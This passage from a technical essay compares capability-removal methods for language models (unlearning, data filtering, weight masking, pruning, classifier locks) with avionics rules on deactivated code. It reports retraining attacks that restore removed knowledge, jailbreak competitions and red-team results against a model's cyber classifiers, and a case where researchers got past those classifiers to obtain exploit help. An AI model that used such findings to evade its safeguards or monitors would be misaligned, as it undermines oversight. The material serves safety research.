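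Their paper is a survey and an argument, and the evidence for its claims varies. Many experiments show that knowledge returns after retraining. The claim that repeated unlearning may make models resistant to later changes is more speculative, and they report no experiment that measures it. RMU's losses in virology and computer security already illustrate the problem of legitimate uses, so it hardly needs an experiment.

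### What a test of absence would have to show

An unlearned model should be no closer to having the removed knowledge than a similar model that never learned it. This is a more reasonable test of absence than requiring that the model never regain the knowledge, since any capable model can learn virology if somebody trains it on enough virology.

Suppose an unlearned model scores 26 percent on a four-choice exam and a comparison model that never saw the subject scores 25 percent. After the same short retraining, the unlearned model scores 60 percent and the comparison model 30 percent. The unlearned model's larger gain shows that it still had much of the knowledge, even though the two models' first scores were nearly equal.

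A convincing test would have to establish all of the following about the model that will run in the aircraft:

- No wording, conversation or other input gets more of the forgotten knowledge from it than from the comparison model.
- No form of retraining restores the knowledge faster than it teaches the comparison model.
- The model cannot rebuild the ability from what it still has.

Barez and colleagues ask for similar checks, including whether the knowledge can be rebuilt indirectly or recovered through deliberate attempts. Each condition is hard to verify because it has to hold against every possible attempt. Even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a single success with another attack would prove that it remains. Lee and colleagues rightly reported the most successful attack at each stage instead of the average, but a better attack might still exist.

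Building a comparison model for a large model is expensive because it means training from scratch on filtered data. A company that had done that could install the comparison model in the aircraft and would not need unlearning. Researchers can avoid the expense by working with small models, as Lee and colleagues did, but they then have to assume that large models behave the same way. The comparison model might also be able to rebuild the ability from harmless knowledge, in which case matching it would not satisfy the third condition.

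Showing that a line of code is gone is far simpler than showing that a model has unlearned something. An engineer searches the source file, compares it with the previous version and checks the executable object code. The result does not depend on anyone's skill at designing attacks. Comparing a model's weights before and after RMU produces only a long list of changed numbers. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists this among RMU's limitations, noting that the changes are as uninterpretable as the weights.

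Deleting a line does not prove that the program has lost the unintended function, however. The bench switch could be gone while another routine silenced the same warning for a different reason. Structural coverage helps to find such routines, though an FAA research report describes it only as supporting the demonstration of "the absence of unintended function". Developers can be reasonably confident about the whole program because each remaining line is linked to a requirement, whereas the weights that remain after unlearning have no comparable links.

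The exception Pothon describes for extraneous code left in the source leads to the same difficulty. A company could keep the knowledge out of future releases by repeating the unlearning and its tests on every new version of a model. But it would also need a test that shows the knowledge is absent from the weights in the aircraft.

### Removing what is listed and keeping what is listed

Even a perfect unlearning method with a perfect test would not do what DO-178C does. Engineers who use unlearning list the hazards and remove only those, whereas developers who follow DO-178C list what the aircraft needs and remove any code that doesn't serve those needs. If engineers could apply both approaches to abilities without error, the results for the airline's message summariser would differ as follows.

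| Ability | Required? | On the hazard list? | After unlearning | Under DO-178C's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a weather message | Yes | No | Kept | Kept |
| Help to make a pathogen | No | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| Recognise a toxic substance in a cargo message | Yes | Yes | Removed | Kept |
| Write a persuasive letter | No | No | Kept | Removed |
| An ability that nobody has discovered | No | No | Kept | Removed |

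The last row matters most. Unlearning leaves an undiscovered ability in place because nobody can put it on a hazard list. Under DO-178C's rule, the absence of a requirement is enough reason to remove the ability, even if nobody knew about it beforehand.

Omissions from the two lists also have different effects. If engineers leave a hazard off the list, the model keeps a dangerous ability but still does its job well, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the mistake. An aircraft whose developers leave out a requirement lacks a function that somebody wanted, and testers or pilots may notice. There is no guarantee that they will, as the missing alert on the 737 MAX showed, but people at least know what they expected the aircraft to do.

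A hazard list written for public chatbots would also miss much of the risk in a cockpit. WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The clearance reader is more likely to do harm by mistaking an air pressure for an altitude, which a test of hazardous knowledge would not detect.

One could reverse the lists, making clearances the retain set and everything else the forget set, but RMU is poorly suited to this. Clearances consist of ordinary English and numbers, which also appear throughout the forget set, so the forget loss would push activations towards noise on text very similar to the text the retain loss protects. Li and colleagues found that RMU works better when the two sets are clearly different. A company could instead distil only the model's answers to clearance messages into a network with random weights, but that would be training a narrow model from scratch.

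## Training a model without the unneeded capability

Data filtering leaves unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, much as a programmer can avoid writing the bench switch instead of deleting it later. This avoids a problem with unlearning, which often leaves the knowledge hidden in the model's weights. However, someone has to find the unwanted material among hundreds of millions of documents before training starts.

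### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of hazardous biology out of several models they trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, slightly fewer than the 8 billion in the hypothetical clearance reader.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that, in a labelled set of biology papers, had at least 40 percent of their occurrences in the hazardous ones. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 92 percent of about 410 million, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated the probability that each remaining document was hazardous, and the researchers discarded any document that scored above about 1 percent.

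Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and exam-style questions. A "strong" version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the web text and 9.4 percent of the final material. A "weak" version used the classifier for the final material and discarded only 5 percent of it. Even when the classifier was used throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

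The team tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the exam that researchers also use for unlearning. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on it, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, the team measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, without showing it the options together. Guessing would score 25 percent on both tests.

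| Percentage correct | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filters removed 42 to 50 percent of the model's advantage over guessing when it saw the answer options together, and nearly all of that advantage when it did not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice exams. That would explain the difference, but the second test is also harder. The unfiltered model scored only 36 percent on it, so a model with a little hazardous knowledge might still score no better than chance.

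Filtering hardly affected general knowledge. The team checked whether the filtered models did badly on hazardous biology only because they had seen fewer exam questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more questions from other subjects. Both models' hazardous biology scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them barely changed.

### Later training and information in the prompt

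On these first scores, filtering looks worse than RMU, the unlearning method that removed 79 to 89 percent of other models' advantage over guessing. Its benefit appears when someone trains the model again. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The main safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text.

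The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who could run it for that long could probably run it for longer. The researchers expect good training texts to be harder to obtain than computing time.

An avionics company would care more about accidental recovery. Training the models on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. A company that bought a filtered model could therefore train it on thousands of clearances with less risk of restoring what the filter had kept out. It would still have to check that the clearances contained none of the unwanted material.

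The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a relevant abstract in the prompt.

The clearance reader needs the same general ability, because it must use information in messages that were not in its training data. The risk therefore depends on what text can reach the model. Air traffic control messages do not contain virology papers, but an assistant with web search could find one.

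This limitation could also be useful. An airline's message summariser has to recognise toxic cargo, and filtering out dangerous chemistry might prevent it from doing so. The airline could supply an approved list of dangerous substances with each message. Engineers could trace the list to a requirement and review every entry, which they cannot do with knowledge stored in weights.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness. They point to two other studies in which models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. Their explanation is speculative, but it suggests that a filter would do little to reduce the clearance reader's ability to persuade, because a model can learn persuasion from almost any collection of ordinary English.

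### Text that a filter misses

The *Deep Ignorance* word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. If 1 percent of the 410 million training documents were hazardous and the list worked equally well on them, it would miss about 80,000. Only 44 percent of the documents it flagged in that test were hazardous, so the strong filter probably discarded a lot of harmless science.

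Anthropic's experiment shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. The classifier that did best on these examples needed too much compute to run on all the training data. When the researchers used it to check the decisions of a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial examples.

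Using only the classifier that needs less compute worked better. It reduced the score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. Scores on general tests did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, and they did not test whether later training would restore the knowledge.

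A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents also has trouble with documents that mix wanted and unwanted material. A page about indoor farming, for example, may contain one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. The other version replaced them with a blank marker.

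The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With blank markers, the largest one predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents filtered out, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were also correct much less often, although the paper gives the reduction as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

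When the researchers filtered out whole documents, the advantage over unlearning was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. To restore the largest model's performance, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as after RMU, the unlearning method. When the researchers replaced medical tokens with blank markers instead, the attacker needed 13 times as much. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, but they show that filtering does not always make a model "more than ten times as resistant".

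Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of labelling errors by randomly switching some of the labels. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors made less and less difference. Setting the classifier to remove more text compensated for its mistakes, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well. Random switching may understate the problem, because a real classifier might consistently miss one unfamiliar topic, which the model could then learn thoroughly.

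The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A simple classifier could separate medical tokens from others using their activations almost as well as it could using an unfiltered model's, but it did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If chemistry works the same way, a filtered cargo summariser might detect that a message concerned a dangerous substance without identifying the kind of danger.

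### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Developers can leave the unwanted text in the training data and reserve some of the network's weights to store what the model learns from it. After training, they set those weights to zero.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 700 million weights. The researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They removed those neurons, then retrained the model on some virology text. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before the removal on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 on general web text. If the error uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct token about 17 percent less probability on hazardous text and 3 percent less on general text. Labelling only 20 tokens made a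 clear difference, but the model had by no means forgotten virology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. It treats text differently according to its label:

| Label on the text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that training may change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove this subject | All | Reserved weights only |
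| Keep this subject | All except the reserved ones | General weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Suppose training on a sentence about viruses would normally change a general weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and a reserved weight from 0.10 to 0.16. If the sentence is labeled "remove", the general weight stays at 0.50 and the reserved weight still rises to 0.16. When training ends, the developers set the reserved weight to zero.

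The method tolerates missing labels because similar text tends to use the same weights. Once the reserved weights have learned about viruses, an unlabelled sentence about them will mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this when they trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories and then tried to remove the Spanish. As they left more of the Spanish unlabelled, ordinary filtering quickly became less effective, while masking weakened more slowly. The masked model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one, though.

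Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using labels from a real classifier. The masked model kept more general knowledge than two filtered models did for the same loss of biology, but needed 6 percent more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge. Restoring its biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Their method therefore protects better than filtering against labelling errors, but hardly any better against retraining.

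Deleting reserved weights is more like deleting code than unlearning is. An engineer can list the weights beforehand and later confirm that every one is zero, but can't as easily confirm that they held all the unwanted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues tested models with 8 million to 64 million weights and found that some of this knowledge leaked into the general weights, though less in larger models.

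Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that gives each of several subjects its own removable module. AE Studio, an AI company, carried out the research with Anthropic. In one experiment, the four modules held virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. A developer can keep or delete each module separately, so one training run produces 16 possible models. GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and resisted retraining about as well. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, so they do not show how well a model with a deleted module could do practical work.

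An aircraft company could treat such modules much like the floatplane code in the landing-gear routine. It could keep a module that meets a requirement in the aircraft types that need it and delete it from the others. But every version would have the same general weights, along with any surplus capability that nobody had assigned to a module.

### Keeping only the allocated function

Like unlearning, all these methods start with a list of subjects to exclude, whereas DO-178C starts with the required function. The most direct equivalent of the DO-178C approach for the clearance reader would be to train a new network only on air traffic messages and the correct values for its fields.

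Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, show why training a model without the unneeded capability might not work. In their task, a network is given a string of ones and zeros and has to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple versions each involved four positions, and a harder version combined all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone did.

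The simple tasks helped because a network could first learn four small counts and then combine them. The clearance reader might similarly need practice with ordinary sentences before it could understand a garbled transmission. Michaud and colleagues admit that their task is contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The result shows that a narrow skill sometimes requires broad training, but not that reading clearances does.

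If broad training is necessary, engineers can try to narrow the model afterwards. One method is pruning, which removes neurons or other parts. The engineers switch off each neuron, measure how much the error on the wanted task changes, and remove the neurons that matter least. They then train what is left on the wanted task to repair the damage.

The researchers also tried preparing a network for pruning by adding a penalty during further training:

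```
total = task error + lambda * sum of neuron sizes
neuron size = square root of the sum of its squared weights
```

A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 has a size of 5. If `lambda` is 0.001, the neuron adds 0.005 to the total. Training will tend to shrink it towards zero unless it reduces the task error by more than that. Nobody has to list the unwanted abilities, because the penalty applies to every neuron and only helping with the wanted task offsets it. This method comes closer to DO-178C's rule than the others here.

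The penalty worked well on the made-up task. Without it, brief retraining could often restore some of an unwanted skill to a pruned network, because the wanted and unwanted skills shared neurons. When they trained with the penalty, the researchers could prune the network further and could not recover the unwanted skill at all.

One experiment compared pruning a network of 2,400 neurons with training small networks from scratch, in some cases by distillation from the large one. The goal was a small network that recognises handwritten even digits. Pruning needed less data to reach 97 percent accuracy at a given size, and it produced smaller networks than the other methods could reliably achieve.

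For language models, the wanted task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned up to 80 percent of the neurons in certain blocks of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, and found that further training could still recover the lost performance. Pruning again needed less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach the same accuracy at the same size. They call this comparison tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model.

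Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned digit and language models only on the wanted tasks, so it is unknown how much unneeded capability remained. The digit network might still have recognised a 7, and the Python model might still have explained a chemical reaction. There is some reason to doubt that pruning removed the language model's other abilities. After retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least useful for Python, so the pruning had apparently not found separate groups of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. A model can therefore lose most of its neurons and do one job well, but its small size does not show that it can do nothing else.

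A mixture-of-experts model looks easier to narrow because its layers are already divided into many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. A small router selects a few of them for each token. Engineers could run the clearance tests, record which experts the router selected, and delete the rest. This would resemble using structural coverage to find unexecuted lines of code, and the deletion itself would be easy to verify.

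However, an expert that helps to read clearances could also help with chemistry, and the experts share other parts of the network that would stay in place. The engineers could also delete an expert needed only for rare phrases in clearances if their tests contained none of those phrases. To find out whether deletion had narrowed the model, they would have to test the abilities they meant to remove as well as the reading of clearances, including after some retraining, because a perfect clearance score would not show that the other abilities were gone.

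### Abilities built from harmless knowledge

A model could still acquire a hazardous ability even if a filter removed every hazardous document from its training data. Barez and colleagues raised this problem for unlearning, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge it in their own method. Their classifier identifies text that contains medical knowledge, but other text may also contribute to medical ability.

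The Wikipedia experiment provides a little evidence on how much knowing related subjects helps a model relearn a missing one. Shilov and colleagues trained one model without biology and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The first needed 85 million tokens to regain normal performance in biology and the second needed 92 million, so knowing the related subjects reduced the number of tokens needed by only about 8 percent. But both models relearned biology from biology texts, so the experiment did not measure whether either could have worked out a missing fact from what it already knew.

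The other experiments do not measure this well either. They mostly test a small model on single questions or measure how well it predicts text. A better test would use problems that require several steps, each depending only on facts that the filter left in the data. Researchers could then see whether larger models solved more of them.

Filtering the training data may not remove a capability, because a prompt can supply the missing information. If a company filtered all computer code out of the clearance reader's training data, the model would still learn to follow instructions, handle numbers and fill fields in an exact format. Someone who put a short programming manual in the prompt might then get the model to write a working program. The fixed instruction and the checker would make this hard in the aircraft, but the filter would add little to that protection.

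### Cost and size

Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about five days to train on 128 processors. The computing contract for all the project's training runs came to $476,000. An avionics company could probably afford one run of that size for each function, although these models were less capable than other open models of similar size. Bigger models cost much more to train because the computing required is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the computing.

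Anthropic considers it prohibitively expensive to train a separate frontier model (one of the most capable available) for each set of permitted subjects. GRAM avoids that cost. Pruning could also spread the cost of one general model over many functions. The company would still have to verify each resulting model separately, since testing the cargo summariser provides little evidence about the clearance reader.

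None of the published results above comes from a model known to be at frontier scale. The largest model with a stated size, from *Deep Ignorance*, has 6.9 billion weights, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. Some companies do filter the training data for much larger models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had removed harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the training data of its open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues note that no developer that mentions such filtering has given precise details of what it removed or how it evaluated the result.

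Researchers disagree about whether filtering would still work in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, and the difference between GRAM models with and without a module also widened. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses. O'Brien, writing later on the forum LessWrong, predicted that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

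The clearance reader would not need a frontier model. It has 8 billion weights, close to the size of the models on which O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering and Anthropic tested GRAM, so their results should apply to it fairly directly. But neither group tested a filtered model on a job as specific as reading clearances, where a small loss of general knowledge might show up only when messages are garbled.

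## Safeguards that lock a capability the model still has

Filtering withholds the same knowledge from every customer. To offer an ability to only some customers, a developer can leave it in the model's weights and block everyone else from using it. DO-178C similarly allows developers to keep deactivated code if it serves a recorded requirement and they declare it, lock it off and show that it stays off. In 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names with different safeguards, and it published enough about those safeguards to compare them with each of these conditions.

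### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted organisations that defend critical software. The two models have identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 has extra safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of frontier AI models, as well as one that blocks attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards that its vetted users' work would trigger.

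If a Fable 5 safeguard triggers in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the request and the user sees which model replied. A company that connects its own software to Fable 5 gets a refusal with a reason, unless it has chosen to let Opus answer.

Fable 5's users therefore still get some help with cybersecurity. In one test, models had to write programs that exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of its 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent. Fable 5's safeguards triggered consistently in tests like this one, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives its users about as much cyber ability as Opus 4.8.

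Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer biology restrictions, and says security professionals will get similar access soon. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at release.

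Mythos 5.1 also runs inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which gives them the locked capability for that one job. This is close to giving the model an allocated function.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, but Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that label an exchange as allowed or blocked as it happens.

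An input classifier checks only the request and an output classifier checks only the answer, so either can make mistakes because it lacks the other half of the exchange. For example, "Forty minutes at 180 degrees" could be the end of a bread recipe or of instructions for making something dangerous. An exchange classifier therefore checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested an early system of classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this early system needed 23 percent more computation and refused 0.38 percent of requests from ordinary users.

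The replacement, which Anthropic adapted for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, works in two stages. First, a probe reads the activations that the model computes anyway while producing an answer. A simple probe does one calculation:

```
score = p1*a1 + p2*a2 + ... + pn*an
```

The `a` values are activations, and the `p` values are the probe's weights, learned from labelled examples. If the activations are 2, −1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.4, the score is 1.2. If the threshold is 1, the score is above it, so the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system combines the outputs of both stages to decide whether to block.

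Suppose the probe adds 0.1 percent to the computation for each exchange, the second classifier adds 20 percent for each exchange it reads, and the probe forwards 4 percent of exchanges. The average added computation is 0.1 + 0.04 × 20, or 0.9 percent, compared with 20 percent if the second classifier read every exchange. But the second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe fails to forward. If the probe catches 99 percent of harmful exchanges and the second classifier catches 98 percent of those, the system catches about 97 percent.

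| | Early classifiers | *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23% | about 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per million exchanges | 3,800 | 500 |

The 1 percent estimate comes from Anthropic. The lower refusal rate comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which also reports strong protection after more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

Fable 5 probably blocks far more than 0.05 percent of requests. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the harmless requests the company knowingly blocks a "safety margin". According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic said at launch that less than 5 percent of requests went to Opus. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*,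 described the range of biology questions that trigger this switch as "sometimes comically" broad. If the airline's cargo summariser ran on Fable 5, a message about a leaking box of laboratory samples might well go to another model or get no answer.

### A requirement behind the locked ability

Mythos 5's cyber ability resembles the floatplane lines in the landing-gear routine because one approved configuration uses it and the other should not. Anthropic can also say that the ability is there to help vetted partners defend software. The company that bought the hypothetical clearance reader could not state a purpose for its model's knowledge of chemistry.

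DO-178C would call for a requirement detailed enough for testers to check the ability against it, as they can with the floatplane lines. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's cyber ability at length, but mainly to measure how dangerous it was. No published requirement states which exploits Mythos 5 should be able to write, so a success rate of 88.4 percent can't be judged a pass or a failure.

A buyer has an even weaker case. If an airline used Fable 5 to sort mechanics' defect reports, the model's cyber ability would be there for Anthropic's other customers and would meet none of the airline's own requirements. Authorities accept this for unused parts of a purchased chip, but the rule for deactivated software does not allow it.

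Some of the capabilities that the classifiers block would not trace to a requirement in any configuration. For example, it is hard to imagine a legitimate customer who needs ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In ordinary software, a routine for this would be extraneous, and developers would delete it. Anthropic cannot delete the ability as easily because it wants Fable 5 to help people analyze malware, which draws on much of the same knowledge.

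### A declared list

Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block and allow. It sorts uses into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by attacking it | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
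| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, analysing logs, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

This is a serious attempt at a declaration and names dozens of activities. But it covers only cybersecurity and lists uses instead of abilities, so an aircraft company could not use it to work out what other abilities the model's weights contain.

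The category of a dual-use request is not enough on its own to determine whether the use is legitimate. Anthropic explains that whether an attack on a network is legitimate or criminal depends on who carries it out and with whose permission. A classifier reading the text usually cannot verify either. Users cannot tell from the list whether a particular low-risk request will go through.

The boundary also depends on other companies' products. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. If a competitor released a better model, some requests would move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one without any change to Fable 5. In avionics, a declaration describes the approved product and does not change when another manufacturer releases a new one.

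Anthropic has proposed a similar scale for grading jailbreaks. Grades run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. This would have been serious when the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A software level, by contrast, depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and is assigned before anyone has found a fault.

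The safeguards have also changed often. Two days after the June release, Anthropic replaced its safeguard on frontier AI development with one that, like the others, routes requests to Opus. It added a new cyber classifier before the end of the month. Fable 5.1 then allowed searches for flaws in source code but still blocked them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to look. Each change may have been an improvement, but in an aircraft each would also have been a new configuration for the company to record, verify and, in many cases, submit for approval.

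### How people tested the lock

Anthropic and outside testers tried to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards before and during its release. A "universal" jailbreak unlocks most or all cyber tasks.

| Tester | Model under attack | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
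| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |

The automated attacker had completed 57 percent of the tasks against Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards, so the new safeguards made a large difference. The competitions are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The UK institute's findings were interim, and its testers were still working when Anthropic released the model. Even so, those findings make it hard to treat the blocked abilities as inaccessible.

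Anthropic reports similar results for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing without getting a working exploit from the model alone. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that obtained useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or ambiguous questions. Anthropic judges that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

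The most serious challenge came three days after the June release. The US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone until the controls ended.

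Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, which suggests that little of Mythos 5's special ability had become accessible. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts routine programming more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Unlike deleting the bench switch from the gear routine, this repair did not stop the behaviour every time, even though Anthropic knew exactly which behaviour it wanted to stop.

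### Assurance for the protection mechanism

If accidentally turning on a locked function could destroy an aircraft, the mechanism that keeps it off would need Level A evidence under the safety assessment. For the floatplane code, that mechanism is a setting and a few lines, which testers can cover completely.

Fable 5's mechanism includes two trained networks, which are no easier to trace than the main model. A company that adds a classifier to control an untraceable model therefore has a second untraceable model to justify. EASA's initial limits on neural networks also would not allow a classifier to be the only safeguard against a catastrophic or hazardous failure, so a conventional program would have to prevent it.

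A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. Anthropic had to train a separate one for the version of Opus 4.8 that it used in the public competition. An aircraft company that trained its model further would have to show that the old probe still worked or train a new one.

The protection mechanism must also not interfere with the active functions. Anthropic repeated part of its behavioural tests on Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on and found slight declines on several measures, because some conversations continued with an older model that behaved somewhat less well. Such declines may be acceptable in a chatbot, but in a cockpit the older model would need its own evidence that it could perform the allocated function, including answering within the time limit.

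### Measured blocking rates and missing paths

Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, give the clearest measured rate. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Mythos 5 tried each flaw ten times, for a total of 410 episodes of up to 300 turns each. In half of the attempts, it was automatically encouraged to continue if it stopped early. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 episodes.

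Three misses in 410 episodes is a rate of 0.7 percent. If the episodes were independent, the true rate would be below about 1.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ten episodes shared each flaw, so they were not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger. Nobody tried to hide that the model was working on an exploit, so the test is quite informative about accidental activation but less informative about attackers, who would try to hide it.

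The safeguards also took 27 turns on average to flag an episode. That may be early enough for a task that needs hundreds of steps, but it is too late to prevent harm that a model can do with its third action.

A low miss rate can still add up. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, then:

```
chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 - 0.99^n
```

That comes to 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 459. Real attempts are not independent, which often increases the risk, because a wording that worked once will probably work again and whoever found it can share it.

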